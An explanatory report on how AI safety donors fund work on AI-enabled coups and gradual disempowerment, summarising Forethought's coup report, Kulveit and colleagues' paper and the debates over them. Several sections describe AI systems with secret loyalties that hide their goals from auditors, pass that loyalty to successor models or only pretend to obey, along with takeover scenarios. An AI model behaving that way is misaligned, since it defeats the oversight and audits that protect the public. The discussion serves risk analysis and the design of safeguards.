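# Power concentration and gradual disempowerment in the priorities and grants of AI safety donors

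## The donors, the risks and how a priority can be measured

AI safety philanthropy is private giving that aims to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for research, policy work, training programmes and campaigning, and much of it comes from a few very rich people through a handful of organisations. For most of the field's history, donors worried mainly about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Around 2024, several donors began to write about a danger that could arise even if AI does more or less what somebody wants, which is that most people could lose power. A small group might use AI to take over a state, or people might gradually stop mattering to the economy and to governments. It is hard to tell whether donors changed their funding to match what they wrote, because many grants are not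 labelled by the risk they address.

### Four donors

The largest of the four is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", in the words of its communications director in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. Other donors now contribute too, giving over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 up to November (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of the outside money went to global health, the Chronicle of Philanthropy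 reported, so the AI grants are probably still mostly Tuna and Moskovitz's money. To make a grant, a staff member finds a candidate, typically investigates for one to three months and writes up the case, and then managers and senior leaders approve or reject it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a website that publishes grant recommendations but doesn't distribute grants. The money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped to create Skype. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn had arguably done more than any other technology investor about the threat from AI. SFF arrives at its recommended amounts by a method it calls the S-Process. Several evaluators, called recommenders, read the applications. For each applicant, a recommender draws a marginal utility function, which is a curve showing how much good another dollar would do when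 the applicant already has $50,000, $200,000 or $1 million, for example. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how far he wants to defer to each of them. Software calculates grant amounts from both sets of curves, and everyone can make revisions as the discussion goes on. In the 2025 round, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Since 2024, two extra panels have judged applications with freedom and fairness in mind.

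The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, is funded largely by one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it a large unconditional donation, part of which serves as an endowment. Buterin has no say in how FLI uses the money, according to FLI's *Finances*. A board of five directors, including Tallinn, a past donor, oversees the institute.

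Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. It works with people who give more than $1 million a year, rather than drawing on a single fortune. According to Longview's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, these donors can fund recommended grants themselves or put money into one of its funds. Longview recommends a grant if at least two of its staff think the opportunity is exceptional. Donors who fund grants themselves make the final decision on each one, but staff decide the grants for at least one of the funds, the Frontier AI Fund.

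These donors are partly connected. Tallinn funds SFF's rounds and sits on FLI's board, and Coefficient gave Longview general operating support in its early years. If all four name the same risk, that is weaker evidence than if four unconnected donors did.

### The risks

The worst outcome of misalignment is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from humans. The newer worries are mostly about harm caused by people. The umbrella term for them is extreme power concentration, which Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* defines as a small group using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else's lives.

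One route to concentrated power is an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of state power by a person or small group that advanced AI makes possible. *AI-enabled coups*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Another route is autocratic capture, in which people already in office, or in charge of a company, use AI to escape elections, courts and other checks. This distinction follows one drawn by Forethought researcher Tom Davidson in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, between "autocratisation" by elected leaders and coups by the military or by private groups that build their own armed forces.

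Gradual disempowerment means that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them. It can happen without anyone plotting it and without a single seizure of power. The phrase comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

In a republic whose army, ministries and large firms all run on AI systems from one company, voters could lose power in three ways. In an AI-enabled coup, the company's chief executive, who holds no public office, has secretly trained the systems to obey him. One weekend the army's drones stop responding to the generals, and by Monday he governs. In autocratic capture, the elected president replaces the prosecutors, clerks and officers who might refuse an order with AI systems that never will. She ignores the courts, keeps her opponents under constant surveillance, and wins a third and a fourth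 term. This takes perhaps ten years and gives more power to someone who already had a good deal of it. In gradual disempowerment, nobody plots to take power. Firms and ministries replace staff with software because it is cheaper, the government comes to rely on taxes from data centres instead of wages, and each government has slightly less reason than the last to care what voters want. After forty years, elections still take place but change very little. Voters have lost their power without any general or president gaining it, and events depend on interactions between AI systems and institutions that no person steers.

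A single grant can address both misalignment and coups. An AI system with a secret loyalty, for example, has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its apparent purpose. If an army's drones were secretly loyal to a chief executive, they would be misaligned from the army's point of view but aligned from his. A researcher who develops tests for hidden goals in AI systems is therefore working against both risks, and how the grant is classified may depend on how the applicant introduces the work.

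Differing uses of the word "alignment" also cause confusion. Kulveit and colleagues use it for how far any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want, so in their terms a slow loss of human influence is a kind of misalignment. Donors usually use the narrower sense, which concerns the goals of AI systems and is the one that makes a comparison possible.

### From a statement to a payment

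A donor can turn a concern into funding in four steps: a strategy statement, a call for proposals, an award and a payment. Many grants skip one of the first two.

A strategy statement sets out which dangers a donor takes seriously and what kinds of work it wants to support. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, which Berger and Oehlsen wrote before the renaming, lists several paths to disaster, including authoritarian misuse and loss of control over AI agents. It then sorts Coefficient's AI grantmaking into three pillars: visibility into what AI systems can do, safeguards, and the field's capacity, meaning its people and institutions. Work under one pillar can address several dangers. A fellowship for young policy staff, for example, belongs under capacity and may help about equally against a rogue AI and a would-be dictator. Such a list doesn't show how much money goes to each item,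 and a donor can add an item just by writing a sentence. The essay also belongs to a series that goes on to make the case for new funders, which may have shaped how it describes the risks. Statements are better evidence of when a donor began to think about a danger than of how much weight the donor gives it.

A request for proposals (RFP), a public invitation to apply for money on a stated subject, is some evidence of a donor's priorities, because staff have to write it, read the applications and reject most of them. But the sum on offer is usually a maximum. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* offered "up to $4M" and warned that the actual total would depend on the quality of the applications. FLI's staff later said that their initial goal was both to fund promising projects and to find out who was working on the problem and how. A donor may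 therefore issue a call partly to learn about the field, and a small total may mean that few good people applied. The lack of a call doesn't prove much either. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes open calls as occasional, since staff find most grantees themselves.

An award is a decision to give a named recipient a definite sum. Awards are the best single evidence of a donor's priorities because the same dollars cannot go elsewhere, but they can include money that is never paid. SFF recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round. When the list came out, recipients already had $6.15 million. Another $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give, and the rest was on its way, subject to practical obstacles. SFF awards also depend on who sits on that year's panels. New recommenders join every annual round, so a jump in awards for a subject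 may mean that Tallinn changed his mind or only that the evaluators changed.

Payment records confirm that money moved. For Coefficient, an award is a good proxy for payment, because over 99.5% of the grants its leaders conditionally approved were later funded. In 2024, the median wait between formal approval and payment ranged from 22 days for most American nonprofits to 76 days for universities abroad. Payment records are less reliable for identifying whose money it was. Coefficient sends grant recommendations to bodies such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust, which do their own checks and make the payments. FLI sometimes pays through a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants), which makes the charity the legal grantor. The original donor's name might therefore not appear in the recipient's accounts.

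Dates and totals need similar care. FLI writes its award letters one year at a time, even for longer projects, so a three-year plan looks like a one-year grant at first. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* leaves 2024 grants that were slow to disburse out of its figure for early 2025, though a bank statement would presumably show them in that period. A total that includes both a gift to a Longview fund and the grant the fund then makes with it counts the same dollars twice.

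Some grants never become public. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that it publishes the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months, and sometimes combines similar grants in one entry. It withholds the rare grants whose publication could endanger a recipient or undermine the work, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Research on coups and autocrats seems more likely to fall under that exception than research on the inner workings of neural networks. Coefficient also stopped writing its short summary pages in mid-2025, which makes the purpose of newer grants harder to judge. Longview offers the first report on its private Frontier AI Fund to people considering giving more than $100,000. These gaps probably lower any public count of power-related grants, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

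### General support and the two counts

The biggest difficulty is that some grants are not tied to particular work. A restricted grant pays for a stated project, and under Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* a recipient who has not used all of it by the end must return the remainder or ask for more time. General support is a grant that the recipient may spend on any of its work. Donors have good reasons to give it. Berger and Oehlsen recall that in the early years their organisation wanted grantees to have room to pursue whatever they thought promising. But a reader of grant records can learn almost nothing from a general support entry about what work the money was for. Every entry in SFF's published 2025 list has some form of general support as its purpose, either for a whole organisation or for a named project inside one.

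There are two simple ways to treat general support grants, which don't state a specific purpose. A strict count includes only grants whose stated purpose is work on power concentration or disempowerment. A broad count also includes the full amount of general support grants to any organisation that does some of this work.

Suppose an organisation receives $1 million in general support and spends $200,000 of it on power concentration and the rest on testing AI models and on salaries for its policy team. The strict count would include none of the grant and the broad count would include all of it, so neither would show what was actually spent on the subject. An outsider usually has no way of learning that amount.

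The gap widens over a whole portfolio. Suppose a donor gives $50 million in a year, including ten grants like that one and a single restricted grant of $500,000 for research on coups. The strict count is $500,000, or 1% of the donor's giving, and the broad count is $10.5 million, or 21%. Recipients actually spend $2.5 million on the subject, or 5%. A critic of this donor could quote 1% and a defender could quote 21%, and both figures would be correct.

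If the records are complete, true spending from these grants lies between the strict count and the broad one. The broad count can grow solely because recipients change their interests. If an organisation that a donor has supported for a decade publishes its first paper on AI-enabled coups, the donor's whole annual grant may enter the broad count that year, although the donor has decided nothing new. The strict count grows only when someone at the donor approves a grant specifically for such work, so its growth is the better sign of a change in the donor's priorities, even though this count misses most of the money in the example above.

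Even a restricted grant may not increase the work it is meant to fund. An organisation may have set aside $200,000 of its own money for coup research before a donor offers it $200,000 for the same purpose. It can accept the grant, move its own money to something else, and do no more coup research than it had planned.

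## The arguments that AI could concentrate power or displace human influence

Rulers, generals and company bosses have always needed the cooperation of many other people, who could refuse. Two works from early 2025 are about what could happen if AI ends that need. *AI-enabled coups*, written for Forethought by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes what an ambitious person could do with a workforce that never refuses. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how everyone else could lose bargaining power even if nobody is plotting anything. The two arguments lead to different views on whom to watch and what to fund.

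### Why a coup takes cooperation

Someone who wants to seize a state needs help twice: to take it, and then to run it.

A coup depends partly on convincing soldiers that it has already succeeded. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers don't want to shoot each other, so each of them wants to end up on the winning side. This is why plotters like to capture radio stations. A plotter may even call the top generals into a room, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone speaks up. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest don't know what their comrades think, but the plotter still needs that tenth to take part. In an established democracy, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, and coup attempts are rare.

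Running the state takes longer and needs more people than seizing it. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through society. Autocratic capture also depends on officials, because clerks can delay work, prosecutors can decline a case, and officers can talk to the press.

### How AI could replace the plotters' helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote, with systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. With such systems, a leader could staff the state with machines loyal to him. Existing military rules make this easier to justify. An American president is commander-in-chief, and drones have never checked whether an order was lawful before following it, so a president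 who asks for obedient robot soldiers can present this as nothing new. Designing a safer alternative is hard because laws, orders and morals conflict, and somebody has to decide what a robot does when a court and a president disagree about what is legal. A war scare would leave less time to decide. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state and never settles which comes first.

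A company executive has no such claim to obedience, so he would need the AI systems that an army or ministry buys to be secretly loyal to him. A particular worry is that AI systems could pass on this loyalty if they come to do most of the work of building their successors. It could then reach an army years later without any outsider noticing.

Davidson told the AXRP podcast that an executive would face a much higher technical hurdle than a president, who can do everything in the open. The executive's AI would have to hide its goals from the army, and somebody might invent a better test years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. An automated army would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and it may be too hard to compromise enough of them. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that an executive who knows his AI can hide its goals from the army should also worry that it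 is hiding goals from him. Davidson didn't think this would stop a company that trusted its own tests, but he accepted that an executive who feared misalignment would hesitate to push his AI into the army, and that this provides some hope.

Exclusive access to advanced AI would help a plotter even if the state had automated nothing. The authors expect access to narrow in two ways. Fewer companies will be able to keep up, because costs are rising, the first company to automate AI research may pull away from the rest, and governments may merge projects for security. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult AI benchmark. Within each company, executives will not need to give human researchers access once they no longer need their work. The authors calculate that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions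 of AI workers, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. A few people with that workforce could design weapons in private or hack into an automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack on such an army not only disables the defender's weapons but also gives them to the attacker.

Each of these advantages makes the others easier to get. A president with a superhuman adviser can ask it how to get obedient robots through procurement, and an executive with obedient AI researchers can order them to build a secret loyalty into the systems they develop. Davidson thought that controlling 10% of the army's machines would be enough if the other 90% did not intervene during a constitutional crisis.

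### Safeguards, and who would keep them

The paper therefore recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into a model or get around a company's security. Armies should buy from several suppliers and divide command so that no one person controls enough machines for a coup. An appendix raises the possibility of a ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home, and of an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. The paper also recommends that independent auditors look for hidden goals, with access to the training data and the inside of the model, and that companies split the work of building a model among separate teams. Legislators and auditors should have access to capable AI, and governments should avoid a single national AI project unless they need one to reduce other dangers.

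An obvious worry is that a leader strong enough to stage a coup is strong enough to cancel the safeguards first. The authors reply that some safeguards, such as the terms on which a company sells to a government, can't be removed without another party's consent. They also think that many people who would seize power given an easy opportunity would not spend years creating one, so removing easy opportunities may prevent most attempts. This second reply seems right and is probably their best. They add that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, which gives everyone, even the powerful, a reason to want strong rules. That reason will weaken as the technology improves and a few people get a fairly good idea of who it will be. Davidson admitted that the problem sometimes feels hopeless to him for countries such as China and Russia, where the ruler has already removed most checks.

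Filan argued that AI that always obeys the law might make states too stable, and noted that the United States began with an illegal secession. Davidson conceded that he had not thought much about how often lawbreaking has done good. He added that nobody can avoid the issue, because an automated army will do something in a constitutional crisis, and its designers will have determined what it does, whether or not they meant to. One option he suggested was for AI systems to predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith.

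Hadshar later said, in an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, that some of the safeguards she helped to propose may move the danger from one group to another. Audits that stop a company from hiding loyalties in its systems also stop a well-meaning company from keeping a way to disable those systems if a government abuses them. Government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company harder but gives officials more power that they could abuse. She compared designing safeguards to drafting the American constitution, where each new check needed another to limit it.

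### Is the danger comparable to AI takeover?

Davidson has called AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. In his comparison, superhuman AI seizes power in both cases, for itself in a takeover and for the small group that controls it in a coup. Much of the protection against one also helps against the other, including tight security, monitoring of what a company's computers are doing, and tests for hidden goals. Preventing takeovers and preventing coups conflict most clearly over centralisation, because a single national project might slow a reckless race and protect models from theft, but it would also put control of the AI within reach of a few people.

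In the AXRP interview, Davidson ranked coups second to AI takeover in importance, and first once he took neglect into account. He also ranked them above terrorist attacks with AI-designed pathogens, though he said he hadn't thought about that comparison in depth. His reason was that very few people want to kill everyone, whereas a great many want more power, and some of those will control the most capable AI. This argument is persuasive about motive, but his probabilities are much less certain. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly his figure for takeover, and called the number "very made up". He explained it by imagining two doubtful steps at about 40% each, which multiply to 16%, then wondered whether he should go higher by including coups by a company as well as by a president. At most, these figures support the view that neither risk is obviously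 negligible compared with the other.

Davidson gave no count of people or money in the interview to support his claim that work on preventing coups is neglected. Some protections against misalignment also protect against coups, so some of the money donors give for misalignment already helps, and the subject is less neglected than it would seem from counting only grants labelled as coup prevention. His claim is strongest for work that has no counterpart in efforts to prevent AI takeover, such as command rules for robot armies and the wording of contracts between AI companies and governments.

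A more awkward objection appeared in the online discussion of Forethought's report. Suppose that AI takeover would waste nearly all of the future's value, while rule by a small group would waste only 10% of it. Suppose also that a coup would end the race to build AI and so rule out a takeover. Preventing the coup would then avoid a certain 10% loss but leave the risk of takeover, so anyone who puts that risk above 10% should prefer the coup. Davidson's own rough estimate of the risk is 10%.

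A reply in the discussion of Forethought's report accepted that the remaining risk of takeover would be much lower after a coup, but even a small remaining risk changes the result. If a 5% chance of takeover survives the coup, and human rule would be a tenth as bad as takeover, the expected loss after a coup is 5% plus a tenth of the other 95%, or 14.5% of the loss from a takeover. Preventing the coup is then worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of takeover without one below 14.5%. The remaining risk may also be higher than 5%. The report points out that a plotter might unknowingly use AI that only pretends to obey him and would later remove him. The result also depends heavily on how bad human rule would be. If it would be half as bad as takeover, the objection holds only for people who think takeover more likely than not. The objection also applies mainly to measures that do nothing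 about takeover, and audits for hidden goals reduce both dangers.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They think people benefit more from the fact that these systems depend on human work and thought, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

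People get much of their influence over the economy from wages. Labour receives around 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People earn money by doing useful work and spend it on what they like, which shapes what firms make. If AI does the work, the money by default goes elsewhere, and firms produce what somebody or something else wants. This can happen without any firm wanting it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and people who expect a machine to take a job stop training for it, which speeds up the change.

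The argument about culture is based on an analogy with evolution. Ideas have always needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, spread and consume ideas could keep such an ideology alive. The paper gives a small early example. In 2023, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their text ended up in the training data of later models. Some of those models now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems because people did most of the spreading.

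States have needed workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. The authors argue that these needs pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights, and they cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that educated their people and became democracies within two generations. Their main example of the reverse is governments that live off oil, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich and have less reason to listen to anyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use the same comparison in the coup report to explain one way AI could make ordinary coups more likely.

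Suppose a state raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. If a tenth of the population stops working and buying for a year to protest something outrageous the government has done, the state loses $8 billion, or 8% of its budget, and the government probably backs down. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work, and the state raises $300 billion, of which $285 billion comes from AI companies and $15 billion from people. The same protest now costs the state $1.5 billion, or 0.5% of its budget. The companies can threaten to move a tenth of their data centres abroad, which would cost it $28.5 billion, or 9.5%. Even ministers who are neither corrupt nor cruel will start to give the companies priority over the public.

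The state in this example is rich, so it can replace lost wages with a monthly payment to every citizen. This solves the economic problem but worsens the political one, because citizens lose the leverage they had from funding the government and now depend on payments it can withhold. Kulveit and colleagues think that losses of human influence will often spread in this way, as one institution tries to make up for the failures of another. For example, if people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI media, the state gains control over what they read. Meanwhile, the companies can use their money to influence both ministers and public opinion.

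Gradual disempowerment, as the argument describes it, could end in two ways. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 risk model, traces the worse outcome in a flowchart from capable AI through widespread adoption and job losses to people who cannot meet basic needs. It classifies the process as unintentional and caused by many agents. Much of the remedy it proposes comes late in the chain, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people have what they need.

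This argument relies heavily on the example of the oil states, probably too heavily. Many of them had weak institutions before they had oil. Norway was already a democracy when its oil money arrived, and it has remained one. The comparison supports the claim that a government's incentives change with its income, but it doesn't show that an established democracy gives in to those incentives. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the police, so Norway doesn't show what happens to a democracy when all of these supports disappear at once.

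### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Davidson published the most detailed criticism of the paper, as rough notes after a couple of days' reading. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge, which makes them cases of misalignment or power concentration. He points out that people without wages can still own things. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to what it costs to run them, and governments can tax the rest. Most people might lose out badly, but somebody would still be in control. As long as people hold the money, they also decide which films, books and AI companions succeed. He finds it hard to see how a few dozen presidents and chief executives, each with a truthful superhuman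 adviser, would lose power. He guessed that disempowerment of everyone despite aligned AI was ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Replying in the discussion that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* prompted, Kulveit says he thinks disempowerment can still happen if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts tolerably well. He agrees that it can't happen if "aligned" means that the AI carries out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, but that is a far higher standard. He also doubts that owning something on paper means controlling it. For example, Britain still collects taxes in the name of the King, who once had a large say in them and now has none. Another participant objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded in the struggle over it.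 This is a good objection because it suggests that people who hold power notice when they are losing it and fight, which fits open conflict better than slow drift.

On culture, Kulveit answered that consumers' tastes aren't fixed. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money, which influence what Elon Musk believes although he is more than ten million times richer. Davidson thought the example interesting but incomplete, because people will own the AI systems that produce the culture. On property, a respondent writing on Kulveit's behalf argued that someone who loses her savings but can still work doesn't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may. This matters for Davidson's best practical proposal, that a state could give each citizen a sum to invest and let them draw only the returns. In the example above, such a scheme would save citizens from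 waiting for each year's payment. They would still depend on the state to enforce their ownership, and they would have no wages to fall back on if it stopped.

Who an AI is aligned to matters as much as whether it is aligned. Kulveit argued that a government's AI could be aligned to the institution, in which case ministers may end up approving whatever the institution's systems recommend. Or it could be aligned to particular people, such as the president, in which case the republic is moving toward a personal dictatorship. If he is right, avoiding gradual disempowerment by aligning AI to particular people leads to the danger described in the coup report. Davidson asked why the humans in office wouldn't foresee this and adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, including protecting its people.

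A co-author of the paper argued that leaders might foresee disempowerment and accept it anyway. A ruler could settle for a hundred years of wealth and power and let his AI do as it likes afterwards, and his rivals would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. Anyone who chose safer but slower AI might also lose out to competitors, so the world could know how to align AI and still run on misaligned AI. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another co-author framed the disagreement as whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, a question that evidence might one day settle. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might compete to make irrevocable threats. The co-author said he was not certain of the answer.

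Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and customers who prefer AI that flatters them. In his scenario, companies stop offering models that give unwelcome warnings, and people come to believe that AI systems deserve to inherit the world because the belief excuses what they are already doing. He found this more convincing than he had expected, even assuming researchers had solved the alignment problem. He still didn't think the risk was large, because AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to answers they can't check. Power would probably also be concentrated enough that the few people holding it could reach an agreement.

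His last argument matters most to donors. He concluded that work on gradual disempowerment could wait because people can study the problem as it develops and use better AI to fix it, whereas a coup may be over before anyone can respond. This is sound if people will still have influence when they notice the problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect that influence to shrink each year and the confusion to grow. If they are right, the best time to act may be before the evidence is clear.

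### Would existing checks hold?

Both arguments depend on the usual corrections failing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) argues that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe or a permanent loss, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how the power does harm and why nothing corrects it. In the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one reader similarly asked why, if everyone is starving while the economy builds golden statues to AI gods, no politician wins an election by promising to stop it.

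Hadshar has given the fullest answer to Qureshi so far. Courts, legislatures and newspapers developed over centuries to deal with people who work at human speed, and they may be too slow for organisations with millions of AI workers. People may not be able to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent change, and wars and unemployment will distract them. Many of those who could resist will be getting richer and may not want to. She expects a country like the United States to keep holding elections. In the elections she imagines, parties pick candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies, and whoever promises the largest handout wins, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment elsewhere. This is a fair reply to the golden statues, but only for the milder outcome in which voters have enough to eat, since starving voters would be much harder to distract.

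She also explained why the result might last. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single world power would have no rivals, and AI might be able to enforce agreements among several powers indefinitely. She said it isn't clear whether the technology for such agreements will ever exist. Her reasons make it believable that the checks could fail, but they don't establish how likely that is. She told Qureshi that the subject was still too poorly understood to set priorities with confidence.

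The process might also stall before the checks matter. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios that examines Kulveit and colleagues' in detail, points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people are displaced. Companies pay for better AI out of sales and investment, and a society with mass unemployment may have fewer customers, angrier voters and less reliable electricity. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI-run firms would become each other's customers. That may happen eventually, but until then people would still have votes and strikes to use.

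### Why a safeguard against one may do nothing for the other

| | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A head of state, general or AI executive who wants power | Many firms, officials and consumers with ordinary motives |
| Speed | Possibly days, though an elected leader may take years | Probably years or decades |
| What outsiders see | Perhaps nothing until the machines move | Most of the steps, but no obvious moment to object |
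| Main remedies | Audits, divided command, several suppliers, shared access to AI | Measures of human influence, limits on AI's role, stronger human control of institutions |

A ministry could follow every recommendation in the coup report and still reduce human influence. It could buy law-abiding AI from three suppliers, have auditors who find no secret loyalties, and ensure that no single official can command the whole system. These measures would make a coup much harder. But if the ministry then dismissed most of its staff because the AI was cheaper and better, it would remove several thousand people who might have refused an order or voted with their own jobs in mind. The auditors would have nothing to report, because every system would be working as intended.

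The remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* would do just as little against someone plotting a coup. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of GDP and the fraction of large corporate decisions that AI makes, among other measures. An executive with a secretly loyal army could seize power while all of these numbers looked healthy. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, both in this paper and in *Position*, its version for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference. Donors who worry about gradual disempowerment would mostly be paying people to work out what the projects should be, while those who want to fund work on coups can choose from a list of fairly definite projects.

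Some work may help with both dangers. Hadshar told Qureshi that she leaned towards tools that help people understand what is going on, such as AI fact-checkers and forecasters that the public can use, and towards giving judges, legislators and investigative journalists access to the best AI. She expects the dangers to arrive together, and poorer, more confused citizens to make a power grab easier. However, a tool that helps people coordinate would also help people plotting a power grab.

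The two sets of remedies conflict in one respect. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent AI companies, so that each can check the others and no single company can equip someone planning a coup. But rivalry among companies and states drives gradual disempowerment, and Davidson's strongest version of the argument for gradual disempowerment required about 20 leading companies that could not agree to stop. He thought that both coordination and a coup would be easier with two or three companies.

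## What donors said about power in their published strategies, 2015 to 2026

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) discussed human abuse of power years before the main arguments about coups and gradual disempowerment appeared in 2025. Its staff wrote about AI as an instrument of control in their first report on the technology, and in 2016 and 2017 they discussed misuse by people before they discussed misaligned AI. But they had no clear plan for preventing misuse, and the subject then became less prominent in their plans for grants. When it became prominent again in 2026, company executives had been added to the people who they thought might abuse power.

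Longview Philanthropy described its concern about power in a request for proposals. Jaan Tallinn's fund acted on a related concern in 2024 by adding its freedom and fairness panels. Open Philanthropy's papers start earlier and show how it ranked this danger against others over a decade.

### Misuse at the head of the list, 2015 to 2017

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2015, was a brief first look at the cause. Its opening summary gave two examples of what could go wrong. People could turn AI into a weapon or "a tool for social control", or someone could create a very powerful AI agent whose values conflicted with humanity's interests.

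The body of the report discusses loss of control first and at much greater length than misuse, which it covers under the heading "Peace, security, and privacy". Staff suggested that governments could use machine learning to sift the data they collect through surveillance, and that more capable systems could be powerful tools for "governments or other organizations". AI might also come to manage a country's military operations, and a rival that anticipated this might upset nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, an adviser who then worked at Baidu and now runs Anthropic, thought this risk might be among the most serious, the least studied and the hardest to address.

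Open Philanthropy thought misuse of AI might be as important as loss of control, and noted that the research institutes most active in the field had not focused on it. A footnote attributes this judgement to a conversation with Amodei, who approved the paragraph, so it may reflect one adviser's opinion more than a settled view among the staff.

Open Philanthropy's staff left open whether misuse or loss of control was the bigger risk, but the research its advisers recommended was all meant to prevent unintended behaviour. It covered how AI systems could learn human values, recognise their own uncertainty, explain their decisions and cope with unfamiliar situations. Staff left for later the question of what policy research or advocacy could do about misuse. The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals that year, which Elon Musk funded, did invite work on whether to ban some autonomous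 weapons, how to protect privacy from AI surveillance, and how a society with few jobs could flourish. Applicants could have answered all of these questions without discussing who would end up in charge.

The 2015 report also includes an early form of gradual disempowerment among its reasons to worry about loss of control. Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student who advised Open Philanthropy, pointed out that people were already handing tasks to automated systems they did not fully understand, such as those involved in the 2010 stock market Flash Crash. He warned that if such systems took over executive functions in government or the economy, the result could be a "loss of sovereignty". Kulveit and colleagues developed a similar warning ten years later.

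*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2016 by Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, argued for making AI a major priority. The first of the three categories of risk he listed was "misuse risks". He wrote that AI could be an enormously powerful tool for "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions", and that the damage could be permanent. He added that such scenarios should not dominate anyone's thinking about AI any more than they would for another powerful technology. The second category was accidents with AI systems. He thought a global catastrophe caused by such an accident was not very likely overall, but likely enough to matter given the stakes.

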